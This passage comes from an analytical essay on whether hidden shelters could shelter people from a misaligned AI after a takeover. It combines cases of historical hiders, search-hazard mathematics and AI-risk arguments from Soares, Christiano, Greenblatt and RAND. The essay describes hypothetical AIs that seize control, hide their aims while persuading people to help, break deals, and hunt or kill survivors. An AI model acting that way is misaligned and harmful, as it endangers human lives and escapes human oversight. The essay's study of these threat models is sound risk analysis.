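People hiding in Gaza also had advantages that a shelter would lack. About two million people lived around them, so a man walking down a street or a delivery of food was not unusual. They could move through the tunnels when soldiers approached, and other fighters told them where the soldiers were. Gaza is good evidence that people underground can escape dense surveillance from above for a year or two, but much weaker evidence that they can do so while staying in one place.

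### Holdouts and hermits

The Lykovs, a Russian family from the persecuted Old Believer branch of Orthodox Christianity, fled into the Siberian forest in 1936. In 1978, a helicopter pilot looking for somewhere to land a team of geologists saw their garden on a mountainside, about 240 kilometres from the nearest settlement. They were less isolated than the popular story suggests. Agafia Lykova, the last survivor, said in 2019 that local people had been in touch with the family over the years, and a newspaper had written about them in the 1950s. They stayed out of reach for so long partly because nobody was trying very hard to find them.

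Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier who refused to believe that the Second World War had ended, hid on Lubang, a Philippine island of only about 125 square kilometres. Search parties left leaflets, newspapers and messages from his family, but he took them for enemy tricks. He and his companions stole food and burned crops, and a police patrol killed his last companion during one such raid in 1972. A Japanese traveller found Onoda in February 1974, but he surrendered only after his former commander came to Lubang and ordered him to. People in a shelter would also have difficulty recognising a genuine all-clear, and they would have more reason than Onoda to suspect a trick.

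Christopher Knight lived alone in the woods of Maine from 1986 to 2013, a few minutes' walk from holiday cabins. He avoided lighting fires because of the smoke, and stayed in his camp when there was snow on the ground. He broke into cabins about 40 times a year for food and fuel. In 2013, a game warden installed a hidden motion alarm in the kitchen of a summer camp that Knight often burgled, and soon caught him there.

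The risk of arrest during each burglary was probably close to zero for most of those years, then became very high on the night the alarm was installed. The average of one arrest in about 1,000 burglaries, or 0.1%, doesn't show this change. Hiders who judge a routine by how often it has worked can't tell when a searcher has installed a new sensor.

### Jews in hiding under German occupation

The best evidence on large numbers of people in hiding comes from Jews who hid from the Germans during the Second World War. Historians can estimate how many hid and how many survived, so the record is not limited to people who were caught. The figures below are based on work by Marnix Croes and others on the Netherlands, Gunnar Paulsson on Warsaw and Richard Lutjens on Berlin.

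| Place | Went into hiding | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | about 28,000 | about 16,000 | 57% |
| Warsaw | about 28,000 | about 11,500 | 41% |
| Berlin | about 6,500 | about 1,700 | 26% |

These percentages are not betrayal rates. Paulsson estimated that about 17,000 of the Warsaw group were still alive just before the city's uprising in 1944, so many of the deaths came in the fighting and its aftermath. Roughly 3,500 others had left their hiding places in 1943 because the Germans seemed to be letting Jews with foreign papers emigrate through the Hotel Polski. The offer was a trap, and most of them died.

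The totals are also uncertain because people in hiding avoided leaving records. Many "hid" by living openly under false names, which is hardly comparable to living in a bunker. Dutch estimates of how many people the police caught rely partly on camp records of "punishment cases", which also included people arrested for other offences.

People in hiding needed helpers, but helpers could also put them in danger. Paulsson estimated that 70,000 to 90,000 people helped the 28,000 hiding in Warsaw, or about three helpers each, while 3,000 to 4,000 blackmailers and informers preyed on those in hiding. In the Netherlands, the police paid searchers a bounty for each Jew they delivered. Croes found that survival varied greatly between Dutch districts, and thought a major reason was how hard the local German police hunted.

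The cause of discovery can remain unknown even in a famous case. Anne Frank and seven others hid behind an Amsterdam office for two years until police raided the building in August 1944. Most people assume that someone betrayed them, but in 2016 the Anne Frank House suggested that the police might have been investigating illegal work or ration-coupon fraud at the address and found them by accident. If so, the group's food supply may have exposed it without an informer.

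### Is human contact really the main danger?

In most of these cases, hunted people were discovered because of other people or their need for supplies. No remote sensor found any of them without help. There are several reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from this.

Nearly everyone in the record depended on outsiders, so contact with them would appear in most discoveries even if it were only moderately risky. A fair test would need many groups without outside contact for comparison, and hardly any exist. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is in Gaza, where Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military chief, hid from the same searchers in the same tunnels as Sinwar but came to the surface far more often. An air strike killed Deif in July 2024, and Sinwar, who was more disciplined, survived only three months longer.

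It is also hard to separate the role of sensors from that of contact with the outside world, because contact gives sensors something to detect. The CIA located bin Laden's courier through a phone call, and a motion alarm led to Knight's capture, but only because he needed food. Agencies may also leave technical methods out of public accounts. At the White House briefing, an official refused to explain how the CIA had learned the courier's name.

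Past searchers could analyse only a small part of the information they had. One interrogator needed five months and about 300 interviews to work out the network around Saddam, and nobody compared the electricity meters in Abbottabad with the survey. Human contact may have been the main cause of discovery partly because investigators were much better at questioning people than at comparing millions of records. Software could make comparing records the more effective method.

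The people who hid most successfully are missing from the record or appear in it only by accident. Stasys Guiga, a Lithuanian partisan, died of natural causes in 1986 in the home of a woman who had sheltered him, more than thirty years after the armed resistance collapsed. Jānis Pīnups, a Latvian who deserted from the Soviet army in 1944, came out of hiding in 1995, after the last Russian troops had left. The Soviet police found neither of them. Both had help from very few people. This supports the idea that a small circle is safer, but it also shows that a hider does not need to cut off all contact.

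### Five years behind a closed door

Keeping the occupants sealed inside would remove some of the risks of discovery. If a shelter needed a delivery every month and each one had a 1% chance of exposing it, the 60 deliveries over five years would have about a 45% chance of exposing it at least once. The reference shelter stores its food inside and needs no deliveries, so there would be no couriers to follow and no footprints in the snow.

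A shelter can't erase what outsiders already know about it. The prisoners who described bin Laden's courier had learned of him years before the CIA found the house. Saddam and Sinwar could make old information useless by moving, but bin Laden stayed in one place, so the CIA could watch his house from August 2010 until May 2011. A shelter can't move either, so its builders and suppliers could still reveal its location in the fifth year.

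A catastrophe would kill many of the people who knew about a shelter. If 1,000 people knew and one in 20 survived, about 50 could still lead an AI to it. The messages the dead had sent would also remain in archives.

Someone inside might also leave. One of the four men in Onoda's group walked away in 1949 and surrendered the following year. The four spent a combined total of about 70 years in hiding. At the same rate, a shelter with 100 people would have about seven defections in five years. One defection is a poor basis for a forecast, and a locked door and a poisoned surface would discourage people from leaving. Still, the rate would have to be much lower than in Onoda's group for nobody to leave.

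Illness is another reason to leave a shelter. Israeli officials said that even Hamas's leaders occasionally had to come up from the tunnels for their health. Appendicitis affects roughly one person in 1,000 each year, so a group of 100 has about a 40% chance of at least one case in five years. A shelter with a surgeon, drugs and an operating table could treat it, but could not stock treatment for every illness.

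When its stores run out, the group has to trade, steal or grow food, which exposes it to the risks it had postponed by sealing the door. Trading requires contact with outsiders. Knight was eventually caught because he stole. The Lykovs grew their own food, and a pilot noticed their garden. If each person needed a fifth of a hectare, 100 people would have to clear 20 hectares, or 2,000 of the 10-metre squares that AlphaEarth compares from year to year.

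## Whether an AI in control would search, and how long a shelter must stay hidden

Israel, the CIA and the Soviet police all had strong reasons to find the people they were hunting, but an AI that already controlled the world might not care about a hundred people under a hill. Even a badly hidden shelter could survive if the AI never searches, though a well-hidden one may not survive decades of searching.

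### Reasons to search

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the best-known reason in *But why would the AI kill us?* People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt.

An AI might also search for survivors to prevent sabotage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would have reason to stop depending on people and then make sure they could never switch it off. Survivors might reorganise, and a refuge's founders pick its people and supplies to help them do so.

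A sealed shelter is still a small threat. At its peak, the reference shelter would use enough power to run about 100 AI chips, far fewer than the 16,384 used to train Llama 3. The occupants could bring a trained AI model on a hard drive, but they would be much more dangerous after they came out and had more power and equipment.

Even a small threat could justify a search if searching is cheap. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is about $100 million. An AI that stood to lose everything to a rival should be willing to spend at least that much each year to remove a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing. After ten doublings of the economy, a millionth of output would be about $100 billion.

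### Reasons to leave people alone

Replying to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that humans would pose little threat to a very powerful AI. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter thought an AI could run several superintelligent police for every person, because they would not need many resources compared with keeping the person alive.

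These are arguments against killing people, but not against looking for them. An AI can watch only the people it has found, so one that preferred watching people to killing them would have just as much reason to search. If it found a shelter, the occupants might survive, but they would lose any chance of rebuilding without its permission.

An AI might also see no point in hurting people who don't threaten it. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) finds no obvious reason for a sane being to do so, and notes that even selfish humans set aside large areas for conservation. A group that only eats and waits would be less of a threat than one planning to restart industry.

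Even a very weak regard for humans could be enough for an AI to keep them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its long-run resources. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to accept this. It might care slightly about people, or expect a reward from others who do, such as aliens it meets later. After allowing for impatience, competition between AIs and neglect, he estimates about a 70% chance that small motives exist and are enough.

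In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that giving up little by doing something is not a reason to do it. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, but the owner won't send that to a stranger unless he wants to. Greenblatt would agree that the AI needs some motive, so they disagree about how likely that motive is. Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano expects most minds to have messy preferences, and sees many ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that made it.

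Bargaining is the weakest protection for a hidden group, because a sealed shelter produces nothing to sell. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is stronger than humans and wants their goods. If it takes too much, people flee and it has less to take later. Even people who can't flee can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, which gives a patient AI a reason to pay them. But people outside the shelter may also soon have little to offer. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a self-preserving AI would probably keep a deal only until it could take over.

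### Whether extinction takes deliberate effort

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND tried to describe a scenario in which AI would clearly be able to kill everyone. They expected to fail, on the grounds that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Vermeer summarises the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

- **Nuclear weapons** would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads.
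- **Engineered diseases** might come close to killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and many communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them some other way.
- **Greenhouse gases** far stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred million tonnes would be enough, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year.

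Vermeer concludes that none of this could happen by accident. The AI would need to intend extinction, control the key physical systems, be able to keep running without people, and be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to continue after society collapsed, because the first attack would miss some people.

This is a good argument that a present-day AI couldn't easily kill everyone, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that has already taken control. A level-three observer controls physical systems, can run without people, and no longer has to hide its actions from anyone who could stop it. That leaves only one of the four requirements, the goal of killing everyone. It also doesn't need to kill everyone at once, since it could spend decades looking for the last groups. The study covered only three methods, which did not include drones that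 go from bunker to bunker, as in AI 2027.

Vermeer's claim that extinction can't be an accident also conflicts with Greenblatt, who thinks it would most likely be a by-product of industrial growth, but the two describe different situations. The AI in the RAND study has to make its gases without inspectors noticing, while Greenblatt's has already taken effectively all power and can build freely.

### Killing people without finding them

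If an AI's industry makes the surface unlivable, hiding doesn't help. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* points out that a bomb destroys a limited area, while an industrial civilisation keeps growing until it runs out of matter and energy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that an AI might capture all the Sun's light and leave none for Earth.

Heat is the easiest of these dangers to estimate, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the resulting warming as

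ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − R)F))^(1/4) − 1].

- T₀ is the Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvins.
- Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, now about 0.04 watts.
- R is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3.
- F is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre.

Today's waste heat warms the planet by about a hundredth of a kelvin. If energy use grew 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings, the warming would be roughly 12 kelvins, enough to make large areas too hot for people. After about two more doublings, the warming would reach 42 kelvins and the Earth could begin to lose its water.

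Balbi and Lingam considered ordinary economic growth and found that a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1% a year. An automated economy could reach that point far sooner. Binder estimates that, after a slower start of several years, its output could double about every year, or closer to every two years if it didn't burn fossil fuels. At those rates, energy use on Earth would double ten times in 10 to 20 years if it grew as fast as output and the industry stayed on the planet.

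The reference shelter's occupants would come out after five years. Even if waste heat doubled every year, it would have warmed the planet by only 0.4 kelvins by then. If they stayed until the warming reached 12 kelvins, they might still survive underground, but they might not be able to farm on the surface. Where the ground averages 10 °C today, the rock around them would eventually warm to about 22 °C. With 42 kelvins of warming, the rock would reach 52 °C, and the heat would kill them.

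Solar power would cause less warming, because much of the sunlight it uses would have heated the ground anyway. According to Balbi and Lingam's equations, covering the whole planet in perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 kelvins. That would leave no land for fields, and construction would have dug up or built over every shelter's entrance.

An AI with a thousand times today's industry could also have searched every hectare of land long before the heat became deadly, so the heat mainly endangers people the AI couldn't find or didn't look for. An AI would need much less industry to deliberately use the greenhouse gases in the RAND study, and could do so sooner.

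The argument that hiding is pointless depends on several assumptions, and a shelter may still be useful if one of them is wrong.

| Assumption | If it is wrong | How much hiding helps |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can build its own industry | it has only the machines people made | a lot, unless it uses gases or poisons |
| Nobody stops it | people or other AIs halt or contest the takeover | a lot, if the shelter outlasts the fighting |
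| It keeps growing on Earth | it stops growing, or moves into space | little while it is indifferent, more once the group rebuilds |
| It stays in control | it later breaks down | a lot, if the surface is still livable |
| It doesn't care about people at all | it protects some of them | possibly not at all, and hiding could do harm |

An AI that wanted to keep some people alive could not save a group it didn't know about. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a scenario in which an AI overheats the Earth but keeps about a thousand people in a bunker, and their descendants later repopulate the planet. Greenblatt also thinks an AI that cared only slightly about people might destroy the biosphere and keep people alive in a shelter. A commenter on the survey doubted that such halfway outcomes would last, and expected powerless people who are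 in the way to end up dead.

If rival AIs fought for control, they might have few drones to spare for a search, but they would also have less reason to protect the surface. Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover, because an AI that builds a few days faster than its rival could end up with a much larger share of everything.

If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion, which would kill people without a search. The other 10 or so come from an AI that wants people dead or kills them to gain or keep power, and a hidden shelter could most plausibly prevent extinction in those cases. He calls the notes containing these estimates "pretty low-effort", so the split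 is rough.

### How the risk adds up over time

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that searchers find a shelter they haven't yet found. Over a short time Δt, the shelter's chance of staying hidden is 1 − hΔt. Multiplying these chances together over the whole stay gives

S = exp(−∫h dt),

where S is the chance that the shelter is still hidden at the end, and the integral is the total of the hazard rate over time. Koopman's search formula is the special case in which h is constant and equal to Wv/A.

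With a constant rate of 2% a year for 20 years, the total is 0.4, and the shelter has a 67% chance of staying hidden. At 10% a year, the total is 2 and the chance is 14%. If the rate starts at 2% and doubles every two years, the total after ten years is

0.02 × (2/ln 2) × (2⁵ − 1) = 1.79,

which leaves a 17% chance. The table adds a case in which the rate starts at 10% and halves every two years.

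| Hazard rate | Still hidden after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 10% a year | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 2%, doubling every two years | 76% | 17% | almost 0% |
| 10%, halving every two years | 79% | 76% | 75% |

The rates are only examples, since there is no record of hunted shelters from which to estimate real rates. But the trend can matter more than the starting point. The shelter that starts with a 10% rate is more likely to stay hidden in the long run than the one that starts with 2%, because its total risk levels off.

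A level-three observer raises the hazard rate over time because it keeps building drones. Twice as many drones sweep twice as much ground in a day, so if the AI devotes a fixed share of its output to the search, the hazard rate grows as fast as its economy. A doubling every two years matches Binder's estimate for an automated economy without fossil fuels. More drones don't help if their sensors can't detect the shelter, but the AI could invent a better sensor, and the rate would then jump.

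Much of the danger from a level-two observer may come at the start. The AI could compare the world's existing images and purchase records within weeks or months, and a shelter that escaped detection then would leave few new records to check. The detection rate would then be lower, at least until the AI had better software and searched the archive again.

The rate could also fall because the equipment wears out. Air drag slows imaging satellites in low orbits, and many of the small ones would fall within several years, so the AI would have to keep raising their orbits or replace them. Power grids also need constant repair. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's view that, if enough people died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that expected this would probably wait until robots could do the maintenance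 before killing anyone. The search is therefore most likely to decay if the takeover went badly for the AI.

The rate of discovery can fall even when the search is as intense as ever. Suppose half of all shelters have a constant hazard rate of 20% a year and the other half have a constant rate of 1%. The average starts at 10.5%. After ten years, searchers have found most of the first group, and the average among the remaining shelters is about 3.5%. People inside a shelter would not know which group they were in.

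### Several shelters

More shelters make it more likely that at least one stays hidden. If ten shelters each have a 17% chance of staying hidden, and finding one doesn't make the others easier or harder to find, the chance that all ten are found is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%. The chance that at least one stays hidden is therefore about 84%.

Real shelters would probably share some weakness. For example, all ten might have bought air filters from the same firm, with a 50% chance that its customer list exposes every one of them. For each shelter's overall chance of surviving to stay at 17%, its chance must be about 33% if the list stays secret. The chance that at least one survives then drops to about 49%, and adding more shelters that use the same firm would barely raise it.

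| Number of shelters | All independent | 50% chance that one list exposes all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 84% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% |

A shared plan causes a similar problem, because the first shelter searchers find shows them what to look for elsewhere. Shared members may be worse, because a person who helped build two shelters can lead searchers from one to the other. In a network of ten shelters, if each discovery had a 20% chance of exposing each of the others, the first would expose 1.8 more on average. Each of those could expose others, so one careless group could lead to the discovery of most of the network.

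One remedy is for each group to use its own design and suppliers and know nothing about the others. This costs more and prevents the groups from learning from one another's mistakes. It also doesn't protect them from a new sensor that can detect any occupied chamber at 20 metres, since every shelter has people, heat and a hole in the rock.

Separate groups would also have trouble finding each other afterwards, which may matter for recovery. Hanson's minimum population was 100 people, but Vermeer's is a few thousand. By Vermeer's standard, even 1,000 people spread across ten surviving shelters might be too few unless they could join other survivors.

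### Coming out

The occupants would have to rebuild on the surface, which would bring back the detectable signs they had worked to avoid. Fields to feed 100 people would cover more than ten times the area that the shelter's spoil would cover if spread one metre deep. Solar panels producing 20 kilowatts would cover about 100 square metres. Cooking fires, paths and animals would be visible from above. With the satellite coverage assumed earlier, daily radio calls to other survivors would almost certainly reveal the group within a month.

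Signs of human activity would also stand out more in an empty country. A newly cleared field is unremarkable today, but there it might be the only one for hundreds of kilometres. With no new mines, farms or building sites to cause false alarms, an observer would have far fewer places to check.

The risk outside could therefore be much higher than the risk inside. Suppose a shelter has a hazard rate of 2% a year for five years, then 50% a year once its people come out to farm. It has a 90% chance of staying hidden until the door opens, but only about a 7% chance of staying hidden for all ten years. Better concealment underground would hardly change the second figure.

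Recovery also takes much longer than five years. Hanson allowed 20,000 years for it, and to have even odds of staying hidden that long, a group would need an average yearly risk of discovery of about one in 29,000. No group could farm, trade and build towns at a risk that low while a capable AI was searching. The plan works only if the AI stops searching, breaks down or decides to tolerate the people it finds.

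Waiting longer might help. Food for 20 years would weigh about 440 tonnes and fill around 7% of the reference shelter, so storage space isn't the main obstacle. Each extra year inside makes it safer to come out if the search is weakening, but more dangerous if the AI's industry is growing. The occupants would have to choose when to leave without knowing which was happening. After a 20-year stay, those who went in at 35 would be 55 when they started to farm.

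A refuge's best cover would be other survivors. If a disease left 800,000 people alive in groups of 100, there would be 8,000 groups, and an AI that ignored them might also ignore one more village with hand-dug fields. But the refuge's people would have to live like everyone else, without the radios, generators and machine tools they had stored. Using that equipment to rebuild would set them apart from the other groups and give the AI a reason to stop ignoring them.
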